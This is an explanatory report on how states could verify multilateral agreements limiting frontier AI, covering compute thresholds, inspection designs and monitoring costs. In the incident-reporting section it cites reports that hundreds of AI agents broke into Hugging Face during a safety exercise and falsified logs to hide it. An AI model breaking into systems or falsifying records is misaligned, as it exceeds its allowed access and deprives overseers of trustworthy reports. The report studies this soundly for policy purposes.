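# Verification and inspection in frontier AI agreements with many parties

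## What would the parties to a frontier AI agreement have to check?

In a frontier AI agreement, states would promise to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, or at least to warn one another about it. No such treaty exists, but researchers have proposed several, and in 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on the risks of AI. The old arms control problem of how each side can know that the others are keeping their word has therefore become a practical one for AI too. The answer depends on how many parties (states bound by the agreement) there are and what they have promised. Checking a promise never to train a model above a certain size requires very different evidence from checking a promise to telephone the other capital after an accident.

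### The basic terms

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones on many tasks. A model can therefore stop qualifying as newer ones improve, even if it hasn't changed. Developers produce such a model in a training run, a computation often lasting weeks or months in which software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. Both training and inference run on AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. This calculating capacity is usually called compute.

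A treaty needs something firmer than "most advanced", and most proposals reach for a compute threshold: an amount of computation above which a developer must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it, or not carry it out. The amount is a count of arithmetic operations, and the sum behind it is short:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

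An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can calculate an upper limit on what the site could have trained, without seeing the model. As an illustration with round numbers, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would, at 40% of capacity, perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The same run would take nearly five years on 5,000 of these chips.

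The model itself is a poor thing to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current methods for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. It gives five reasons for checking compute instead. Frontier training requires compute. The sites are large enough to notice. Chips are physical objects that a state can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. Operations, memory and connections can be counted. Only a few companies have enough compute for frontier training.

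A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. According to the board, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, the largest runs would use four times as much compute in a year, while the threshold stayed the same. Better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same amount of compute, so a model trained below the threshold next year may be more capable than one trained above it today.

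Monitoring, verification, inspection and enforcement are easy to confuse. Monitoring is the collection of data, for instance by a meter that records how much power a data centre draws. Verification is judging from the evidence whether a party has kept its promises, for instance whether the power use fits the training run it declared. Inspection means visiting the site, which is one way to get evidence for that judgment. Enforcement is what the other parties do once they conclude that someone has broken a promise. An agreement can be strong in one of these and very weak in another. For example, even perfect meters are of little use if the parties haven't agreed how to respond to a breach.

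### What each promise would require

The most modest promise is to report incidents. The company that runs an AI system will often be the one to notice that it has done something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a specialist on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies tell it when something has gone badly wrong. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Reports would thus go from the company to its own government and then to the foreign government, which would see only the last step.

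How much that matters depends on where the damage occurs. The trigger Triolo considers likely is an autonomous agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The victim would then have its own evidence. But an accident confined to a laboratory leaves no trace abroad, so other countries can't tell whether one has been concealed or none has happened. Company records may not settle the question either. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

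If the parties promise to declare large training runs, someone other than the developer has to check the size of the jobs on large clusters. In the scheme the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, a developer notifies its host government or a designated international body before it trains a highly capable model. The compute provider (the company that supplies the chips) then checks that notification before it grants access. This works best when the developer and provider are separate firms with separate interests, because a developer that owns its data centres would be checking its own notification. Even with separate firms, a government that wanted a secret run could pressure both. Other parties would therefore want to compare the declarations with something the declaring state does not control, such as chip sales or their own national technical means (satellites, sensors and intelligence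 that work without access to the site).

Parties may also promise to stay below a threshold. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement of this type, with an upper limit on the compute that anyone may use to train an AI. The checkers then have to measure every large training run, adding up the parts if a developer has split one across several sites. They also have to satisfy themselves that nobody is training at a site they don't know about. Inspectors or instruments could measure the runs at declared sites, which are the facilities a party has reported. The search for undeclared sites would fall largely to national technical means, because inspectors cannot ask to visit a building they don't know exists. The board's options include tamper-detecting meters, added to existing hardware, that track the energy use of chips and the traffic between them,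 but these meters cannot verify what the chips are computing.

Finke expects progress to continue under a cap of this kind through better data and algorithms, even if the limit is below what developers commonly use. A pause, by contrast, would forbid all frontier training, so verifiers would not need to establish how large a run was. They would still need to tell training from inference, because the same data centres would presumably go on serving finished models to the public. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the split of compute between the two could be verified now or in the near future. That may be optimistic for the newest methods, because developers now train models partly by having them generate large numbers of answers and then scoring the results, and on the chips much of that work resembles serving customers.

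The last kind of promise is to restrict research. If algorithmic progress erodes a cap, the parties may want to limit work on algorithms as well. They would then have to know what researchers are working on, which is harder to check than compute because an idea takes up no space, a small experiment may need few chips, and neither requires a building that a satellite could pick out. The researchers' own colleagues would be best placed to observe a breach, so verification would have to rely far more on whistleblower protection than it would under a cap. The board lists such protection as a means of verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

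### Two leaders and many hosts

Much of the writing on verification is about agreements between two parties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure that China and the United States could use to gain confidence in each other's commitments. The focus on these two countries is understandable, since Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state, and the incentives to sign anything depend heavily on that gap. Politicians also describe the field this way. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump portrayed the two countries as the only leading players, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Agreements between two parties are also simpler to model.

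The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agreement that relied on factory records to count chips would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and neither Washington nor Beijing could straightforwardly sign on Taiwan's behalf.

Cloud services are a second gap. The board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to evade checks that rely on locating hardware or tracing its shipment. The US government evidently takes this seriously as an export control problem. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including by Chinese organisations that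 rent computing capacity in overseas data centres. One data centre can involve three states: the one where it stands, the one where its owner is based and the one where its customer is based. Inspectors would need consent from the state where the data centre stands, even if the customer's state made the promise they were checking.

Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign while other countries stay outside the agreement with a much smaller but still real capability. His representative case for withdrawal is a non-signatory that was far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and starts building a data centre. He gives 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre and about four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier facility. On that basis, he recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal.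 He regards this scenario as pessimistic because he expects the signatories to press every state that could host frontier development to join. If they succeeded, the agreement would have many parties, even if it had not been designed for them.

This report has no reliable count of the countries that now have frontier-scale computing capacity. The evidence on concentration is about companies and factories, and it can't easily be converted into a number of countries because computing capacity can be owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. Very few countries appear to have leading developers. A thorough check would require cooperation from more countries than that, but it is unclear how many more.

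### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

After Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held a first round by 24 September. At a summit in Washington the same week, the two governments named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and added a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House account summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). (Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The dialogue was to cover risks and benefits and meet again by November. Which incidents would warrant using the channel, and what each side would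 tell the other, remained unclear.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for Washington, said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The direct channel would let them alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. These plans belong with the first and lightest kind of promise, and an exchange of best practices hardly needs verifying.

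Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has announced their contents or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent later said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

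The US-China understanding on military AI would be a promise about how AI is used, and checking it would mean looking into another state's chain of command, which is a lot to ask. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

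Wider forums have added little so far. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with President Putin of Russia in Shenzhen dealt with nuclear risks, according to Global Times. The summit of the G20 group of major economies will take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with delegations from 34 countries expected, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale la summitul* (2026). AI is one of three pillars of its agenda, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes that pillar as being about pioneering innovation, and another is devoted to deregulation. Trump's remarks at APEC do not suggest that he wants a treaty with many parties. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

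According to reports up to 4 December 2026, none of these arrangements includes mutual inspection. Neither government has gained the right to visit the other's data centres or place instruments in them. Researchers have proposed a common inspectorate, which would inspect on behalf of all parties, but none exists for AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, thinks even the September results may have been close to the most that the relationship could bear. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

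## How many monitoring relations does an agreement with many parties need?

An agreement between two parties, such as the United States and China, needs only two monitoring relations, with each party checking the other. Much of the formal work on AI agreements covers only this case. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a verified pause between one leading country and one follower. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with two players and leaves larger numbers of players to future work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise define verification mechanisms in terms of one party checking another.

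Once several states host the chips, someone has to decide who checks whom. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari come closest to addressing this problem in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They note that two parties can manage mutual inspection, but hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate. They give no formula for the number of monitoring relations, but the calculation is short and isn't specific to AI.

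### If everyone checks everyone

Suppose an agreement has n parties and each inspects all the others with its own staff, an arrangement known as party-on-party inspection. Each party then has n−1 others to check. Since n parties are doing this, there are n(n−1) one-way monitoring relations, each consisting of one party checking one other. A checking B and B checking A together make one monitoring pair, so the number of pairs is half as large:

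monitoring pairs = n(n−1)/2

If each of five parties checks the other four, there are 20 one-way relations, or 10 pairs. A party joining an agreement of n parties adds n pairs, one with each existing member, so each accession adds one more pair than the last. Doubling the membership from five to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

With a common inspectorate, the number of monitoring relations grows much more slowly. The inspectorate has one relation with each party, so n parties need n relations and each new party adds one.

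| Parties (n) | Monitoring pairs | One-way relations | Relations with a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 870 | 30 |
| 193 | 18,528 | 37,056 | 193 |

The last row uses the membership of the United Nations. The two right-hand columns are the fair comparison because both count one-way relations. Party-on-party inspection needs n−1 times as many relations as inspection by a single inspectorate, which is 9 times as many for ten parties and 192 times for the whole UN.

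For two parties the columns are equal, so a common body saves no relations. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, still proposes one for an agreement between the United States and China. This jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use. Its attraction is presumably that each government would learn less about the other than if its own inspectors collected the data. Daley treats the two-party case as a simplification and expects a real regime to need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

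Adding a third party to a two-party agreement raises the number of pairs from one to three. The research institute Carnegie summarised a discussion of nuclear arms control in which participants thought three-way talks between the United States, Russia and China impossible for the foreseeable future. They could imagine the United States negotiating with each of the other two in parallel, while Russia and China consulted each other. These are the three pairs in the table, although consultations are less demanding than negotiations, and monitoring need not be equally close in every pair.

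The number that matters most to a single government is n−1, which is how many other parties it must inspect and how many foreign teams it must receive. Moving from two parties to three doubles both. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts only while both countries gain at least as much from the agreement as they pay for the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In his main example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. This result doesn't carry over directly to three countries, because a third would change the gains as well as the costs. Still, it is a reason to worry about any design in which each party's monitoring costs rise whenever another country joins.

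### When only some parties do the checking

Allies may see no need to inspect one another. If the parties form two blocs, with *a* members in one and *b* in the other, and inspect only members of the opposite bloc, each of the *a* members pairs with each of the *b* members, giving *ab* pairs. Two blocs of five states therefore form 25 pairs, compared with 45 if all ten states inspected one another. The difference is the 20 pairs of allies, 10 in each bloc.

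This count fits much of the thinking about AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, assumes that the race is mainly between two major states or blocs. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the 32 members of NATO. If each NATO member and China inspected each other, there would be 32 pairs, compared with 528 if all 33 states inspected one another. If NATO sent joint teams and received Chinese inspectors under one set of rules, a single pair might be enough.

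Nuclear arms control has produced something similar by accident. The INF and START treaties began as agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union on missiles and other nuclear delivery systems. They gained parties when Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited the Soviet arsenal, but the verification procedures had been bilateral from the outset (Miasnikov 2003, *U.S.-Russian Bilateral Arms Control Regime*). Five parties can form 10 pairs, but a two-sided procedure with the United States on one side and the four successor states on the other needs only 4 of them.

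The bloc count depends on allies continuing to trust each other about whatever is being verified. Two allies that both had leading AI developers might decide to inspect each other's data centres, and each such decision would add a pair to the count.

Alternatively, only the leading states could check. If k leaders each check all the other parties, there are k(n−1) one-way relations. With two leaders among ten parties, that makes 18. Two of these are the leaders checking each other, and they form the only pair that monitors each other. The other 16 run from a leader to a state that doesn't check back. Eight governments would admit inspectors from two foreign countries and send none of their own, which they might reasonably resent.

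They would get some assurance of their own if a common inspectorate worked alongside the leaders. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose roughly this. Their coalition, led by the United States and China, would have a technical body to coordinate verification, and the agreement would also support independent checking by the two leaders. If the technical body checks everyone and the leaders do too, the count is

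one-way relations = n + k(n−1)

or 10 + 18 = 28 for ten parties, compared with 90 if everyone checks everyone. The proposal aims at nearly worldwide membership, where the gap becomes enormous: 577 relations for 193 parties, compared with 37,056. Other states could gather information as well under the draft, so 577 would be a minimum if some of them chose to run full checks.

Each further state that insists on checking for itself adds n−1 relations. If all ten did so, the total would be 100, which is the 90 relations of pure party-on-party inspection plus the inspectorate's ten. An inspectorate therefore reduces the number of relations only if enough parties are willing to rely on it.

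### Relations, sites and visits

A monitoring relation is a standing arrangement for one body to check a party. The number of relations is a poor guide to the amount of work. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban and the United States was asking for seven. Although there was only one monitoring pair, the governments could not agree on the number of visits, inspection procedures or treaty language. Under the INF Treaty, one relation later involved thirty American inspectors living beside a single Soviet missile factory, at Votkinsk, for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They also report that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a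 little over two per facility.

A made-up AI agreement makes the distinction easier to follow. It has 8 parties and 40 declared sites, each belonging to one party. Every inspecting body visits every site open to it twice a year. If the parties inspect one another, each site receives two visits from each of seven foreign parties:

40 sites × 7 inspecting parties × 2 visits = 560 visits a year, or 14 per site

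If a common inspectorate does the work instead:

40 sites × 1 inspectorate × 2 visits = 80 visits a year, or 2 per site

The one-way relations fall by the same factor of seven, from 56 to 8.

The total of 560 visits stays the same however the sites are distributed, because each site always has seven foreign parties interested in it, but the burden on each party varies. If every party had five sites, each would receive 70 visits and make 70. Computing capacity is unlikely to be spread that evenly. Suppose instead that the largest party has 20 sites, the second has 14 and the other six have one each.

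| Party | Sites at home | Visits received a year | Visits made abroad a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 20 | 280 | 40 |
| Second | 14 | 196 | 52 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 14 | 78 |

The parties with the least to inspect at home would have to send out the most inspectors, which seems unworkable. A state with a single large data centre may have few people who can judge what a training cluster is doing, and they will be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Most of the six smaller parties would probably leave much of their entitlement to inspect unused.

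New sites and new parties also add to the work in different ways. Ten new data centres would add 140 visits under party-on-party inspection but no new relations. A ninth party with no data centres would create eight new pairs, but it would make anywhere from no visits a year, if it only read other parties' reports, to 80, if it used its inspection rights in full.

The mixed design falls in between. If a common inspectorate made its 80 visits and the two largest parties each visited every foreign site twice a year, the total would be 80 + 40 + 52 = 172 visits across 22 one-way relations.

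The number of visits falls from 560 to 80 because the parties agree to rely on the same findings, and a common inspectorate is one way to get them to do so. The example assumes that the parties will accept two visits per site from a common body in place of fourteen from seven separate governments. If they insisted on fourteen, the inspectorate would also have to make 560 visits.

### Why the full count is rarely needed

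Technology may also help parties share the work of monitoring. A cryptographic attestation is a digitally signed record that lets an outsider check a claim about what a computer system has done. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a regulator gains little from such a record if it has to verify the record alone, but that a coalition can use the same record across borders if its members agree on a shared verification authority and recognise one another's attestations. In the example, one check of a site could then serve all seven foreign parties. Those parties could also take turns visiting the site and circulate their reports, though each would have to trust what the others wrote.

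Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, notes that each party to a bilateral agreement did its own verification, whereas an outside organisation is likely to do it in a multilateral one. Doubts about the objectivity and competence of such organisations have become a source of distrust. A government with those doubts may want to keep a few monitoring relations of its own as insurance. It would choose the parties that worry it most, and it has no obvious reason to pay for monitoring all n−1 other parties.

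Inspection quotas, which several arms control treaties use, limit visits without changing the number of relations. Suppose no party in the uneven example had to accept more than 20 visits a year. The two largest would receive 20 each and the other six would still receive 14 each, so the total would fall from 560 visits to 124, while all 56 one-way relations would remain. But the quota would cut visits only to the two largest parties. Sites in the largest party would get one visit a year on average, while the only site in each of the smallest would get 14. An AI agreement would do better to base each party's quota on its number of sites or chips.

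Many pairs would also have very little to check. If ten of 193 parties had relevant data centres and everyone could inspect those ten, there would be 10 × 192 = 1,920 one-way relations. If only the ten checked one another, there would be 90. The agreement would still have to cover the other states, since one of them might secretly build a site and the rest would want a right to investigate. They could leave that right unused for years at almost no cost. Counting pairs can also understate the work, because checking one training run may take cooperation from three states if the data centre's host, owner and customer are in different countries.

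Large numbers of relations can still be workable. Tax authorities, for example, run thousands. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information* lists the relationships through which governments send one another data on financial accounts. Each relationship runs from a sender to a receiver, and some are non-reciprocal. According to the OECD's *Exchanges of information under the AEOI Standard* (2026), no jurisdiction sent data to more than 90 partners in 2025. That year's figures add up to about 8,600 one-way exchanges, including some where there was nothing to report. The 118 jurisdictions listed could have formed 118 × 117 = 13,806, so even this dense network reached only about 62% of the maximum.

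Sending a file in a standard format is far cheaper than sending engineers to a data centre, so the tax network is weak evidence about inspections but better evidence about remote monitoring. If meters at declared sites produced readings in an agreed format, a state could send them to thirty governments almost as easily as to one. It would then hardly matter that the number of monitoring relations grows with the square of the number of parties. That growth would matter a great deal for inspections, because they require visits by trained people.

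States have chosen among these designs in past treaties. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Among those in multilateral agreements, 53% had parties inspecting one another, 26% used a body that the treaty had created and 21% used an outside body. Even in the first group, a right to inspect did not oblige every party to inspect every other. The formula n(n−1)/2 gives the maximum number of pairs that parties can form among themselves, and an agreement reaches it only if its negotiators want every party to check every other.

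## Why might more parties make an agreement harder to verify?

Even if the parties could afford every inspection, having more members might make it harder to settle who has cheated, who should pay to find out and how much each party must reveal. Most of the theory on these problems predates frontier AI, and the most developed model of secrecy includes only two states, so applying this work to an AI agreement with many parties takes some guesswork.

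### Punishing one party among many

Two parties can sustain an agreement through tit-for-tat, in which each keeps its promise only as long as the other does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that this works less well in a larger group because retaliation also harms parties that kept their promises. He imagines twenty prisoners, any one of whom could get all the others convicted by confessing. A prisoner who answers one confession with another also harms the eighteen who kept quiet, and they may then start confessing too. Oye sees something similar in the alliances of 1914, when retaliating against one member meant retaliating against all of them.

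Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, who wrote the concluding essay of the same 1985 symposium, call this the sanctioning problem. The parties have to identify the cheater, punish it specifically, and be willing to take on the burden of punishing, which each would rather leave to another party.

Only the first of these tasks is strictly verification, but the other two affect it because governments have little reason to pay for evidence that nobody will act on. If a party to an AI agreement finds signs of a forbidden training run and knows the run isn't its own, it has one suspect among the members of a two-party agreement but nine in a ten-party agreement. The obvious retaliation, a large training run of its own, would also threaten the eight innocent parties. Withholding chips would be more targeted, because a supplier can refuse one customer and still serve the rest. Punishing a cheat may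 therefore be easier in AI than among Oye's prisoners, at least when the cheat imports its chips.

All of this assumes that the parties are tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody cheated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) doesn't have this structure, because racing is too dangerous to be in the interest of even the likely winner. If governments accepted this argument, there would be fewer breaches to punish. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that agreements in coordination games largely enforce themselves and don't need monitoring, because a player that abandons the agreed course harms itself too.

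Governments might still want to check one another even if none of them wanted to race for its own sake. In the stag hunt, another game Oye discusses, every hunter would prefer to share a stag, but the stag escapes if one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit. A hunter who doubts the others has a reason to go for the rabbit first. If each hunter independently has a 95% chance of staying, two hunters will both stay about 90% of the time, but ten will all stay only about 60% of the time. More parties would thus create more need for reassurance.

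Oye's remedy is a regime of shared rules and institutions. His example is CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO members restricted exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet Union. Its list of banned exports defined which sales counted as breaches, so members had no cause to retaliate over other sales. A common inspectorate for AI could similarly apply one definition of a breach and name the party responsible, but it couldn't make any member take on the burden of punishing that party. Oye also warns that setting up a regime can itself require extraordinary cooperation, so the states that most need one may be the least able to build it.

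### Who pays for the watching

Oye argues that when a group can't punish cheats, its members can free-ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others provide. The same reasoning extends to monitoring, because a reliable finding that a party has kept its promise is useful to all the others, whoever did the checking. A government in a two-party agreement knows that nobody else will check the other party, but when there are ten parties, each of the nine that could check a given party can hope that another will do it.

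A standard model called the volunteer's dilemma gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that one watcher is enough, that checking costs each watcher a fifth of what the result is worth to it, and that the watchers decide separately. A lone watcher will always check. If there are *m* watchers, two or more, and all behave alike, each checks just often enough that the others gain nothing by switching between checking and waiting. The chance that nobody checks is then

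(cost ÷ benefit)^(m/(m−1))

The chance that nobody checks rises from 4% with two watchers to 16% with nine, because each of the nine checks only about 18% of the time.

Differences between real governments weaken this result. The United States would presumably watch Chinese data centres with or without a treaty, because it has so much at stake. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also regard the budget cost of monitoring as typically negligible compared with the costs of arming and conflict. The parties most likely to escape attention are those that worry nobody very much, such as a small state with one large data centre that it rents to foreigners. Nine other parties could watch that state, but perhaps none would be keen to.

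Free-riding also requires the party that monitors to share its findings. Intelligence agencies often don't, so other governments have to do their own monitoring or go without. That restores the incentive to monitor, but it also brings back the duplicated visits that make party-on-party inspection expensive.

A common inspectorate with compulsory contributions would end the uncertainty about who is watching, because its job would be to check every party. Some members could still free-ride by paying late or withholding their best engineers. Pooled reports alone would help less, since a government can read them without contributing any. Cutting the membership would leave each party fewer others to rely on, but the problem already exists with three parties, when two others watch each one.

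### False alarms

Suppose each one-way monitoring relation carries a 1% chance per year of a mistaken accusation, and that the mistakes are independent of one another. The 1% is invented. With *r* relations, the chance of at least one mistaken accusation in a year is

1 − 0.99^r

| Arrangement | One-way relations | Chance of at least one false accusation a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties | 2 | 2% |
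| Five parties, each checking all the others | 20 | 18% |
| Ten parties, each checking all the others | 90 | 60% |
| Ten parties and a common inspectorate | 10 | 10% |

On average, the two-party agreement would produce one false accusation every 50 years, and the ten-party agreement with mutual inspection about one every 13 months. For a single honest party, the yearly chance of being wrongly accused rises from 1% to almost 9%, because nine parties inspect it instead of one.

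Coe and Vaynman leave false positives, in which a state that complied appears to have cheated, out of their main model. They say in a footnote that a modest chance of false positives wouldn't change their results much, but that a higher chance makes deals harder to sustain because a state may be punished even though it complied. Their analysis covers two states. With many parties, a modest chance of a false positive between each pair of states can add up to a substantial chance that one occurs somewhere in the agreement.

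How much harm false alarms do depends on how parties respond to them. Parties could probably tolerate one a year if accusers first asked for an explanation, but it would be much harder if accusers immediately stopped complying. Some ambiguity is likely. Daley writes in the security magazine War on the Rocks that seismologists in 1963 couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Similarly, a surge in customer traffic at a data centre might look like an undeclared training run.

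The calculation changes if the parties share their evidence, because their mistakes are then no longer independent. If nine governments read the same set of meters at each party's data centres, and each set had a 1% chance per year of misleading everyone, the chance of a false alarm among ten parties would fall to about 10%, the same as with a common inspectorate. But when the meters did fail, all nine governments would make the same accusation. The false alarm would be more serious, because the governments would seem to confirm one another and nobody would have a separate reading that could expose the error.

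If governments gather evidence separately, the parties could guard against false alarms by acting only when at least two governments had independently accused the same party within a year. Among ten parties, this would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 60% to about 3%. However, a real breach noticed by only one government would go unanswered. With AI that could happen often, since few countries have the satellites or informants to detect breaches. A common inspectorate could investigate a single government's suspicion before the others had to decide whether to believe it. But it would make its own mistakes, and a government that distrusted it might keep making separate accusations.

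### Secrets and a larger audience

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though such agreements could often save them money and inspectors could in principle check compliance. They argue that access good enough to prove compliance may also expose weaknesses that the other side could exploit.

In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. The first state won't secretly arm if

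δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the surplus created by the agreement, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from being armed rather than caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes a period later. A successful effort becomes known immediately, so the bracket is the total chance of losing the reward. If λ is 10% and τ is 50%, that chance is 55%. A greater gain from cheating requires a higher chance of detection, so inspectors need at least enough access to achieve it.

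There is also a maximum amount that inspections can reveal before the monitoring state might prefer to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum they must reveal is no higher than this maximum.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors couldn't investigate the concealment without also learning how he was protected. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. By 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of guilt. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections, but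 not armies or aircraft.

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence that it is the main reason arms control is rare. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal, and that the design of verification comes after.

Daley applies the trade-off to computing, again with only two parties. A data centre that trains frontier models may also do intelligence analysis or military work. Inspectors who measured its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

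In an agreement with n parties, each inspected state has up to n−1 observers instead of one. The damage from revealing a secret doesn't necessarily grow in proportion, because once the most dangerous rival knows it, it may matter little that a friendly state knows it too. But if all observers get the same access, the one that the inspected state fears most determines how much access it will allow. The minimum access needed for verification depends on the observer with the weakest intelligence service, since that observer relies most on what inspectors are allowed to see.

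Adding an observer can narrow the range of access that works for everyone or leave it unchanged, but can't widen it, as long as every observer must be satisfied and the temptation to cheat stays the same. On a hypothetical scale of access from 0 to 10, a rival with good satellites might need level 4 to be confident of catching a breach, and the inspected state might safely allow it level 7. If a second observer has no satellites and needs level 6, only levels 6 and 7 still work. If the inspected state would trust a third observer with no more than level 5, no level suits everyone. This reasoning extends Coe and Vaynman's argument, and it would fail if observers accepted different levels of access or relied on one another's findings.

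Even observers from friendly countries can make a government reluctant to accept inspections. Coe and Vaynman write that Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown France how depleted British military stocks were. Britain had guaranteed France's security against a German attack, and that guarantee would no longer have looked credible. A government today might be just as reluctant to let its allies learn that its AI companies were further behind, or its data centres less reliable, than it had implied. Leaks would also be harder to trace if nine foreign teams had seen the same site.

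Coe and Vaynman think that a third-party monitor that reported only whether a state was complying could in principle avoid the trade-off. But states would have to trust the monitor, and they might doubt its impartiality or suspect that a rival had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programmes. A larger membership means more governments that might try to place a spy on the staff. Even so, protecting secrets from one inspectorate is probably easier than protecting them from nine national teams.

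Pooled reports could expose more sensitive information, because every member would see everything in them. The reports would have to be limited to something close to a yes or no, perhaps from instruments designed to disclose nothing else. A smaller membership would help most if it excluded the observers that the inspected state feared most. In an agreement between the United States and China, each is the observer the other fears most, and both have to be members.

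### More places to hide a training run

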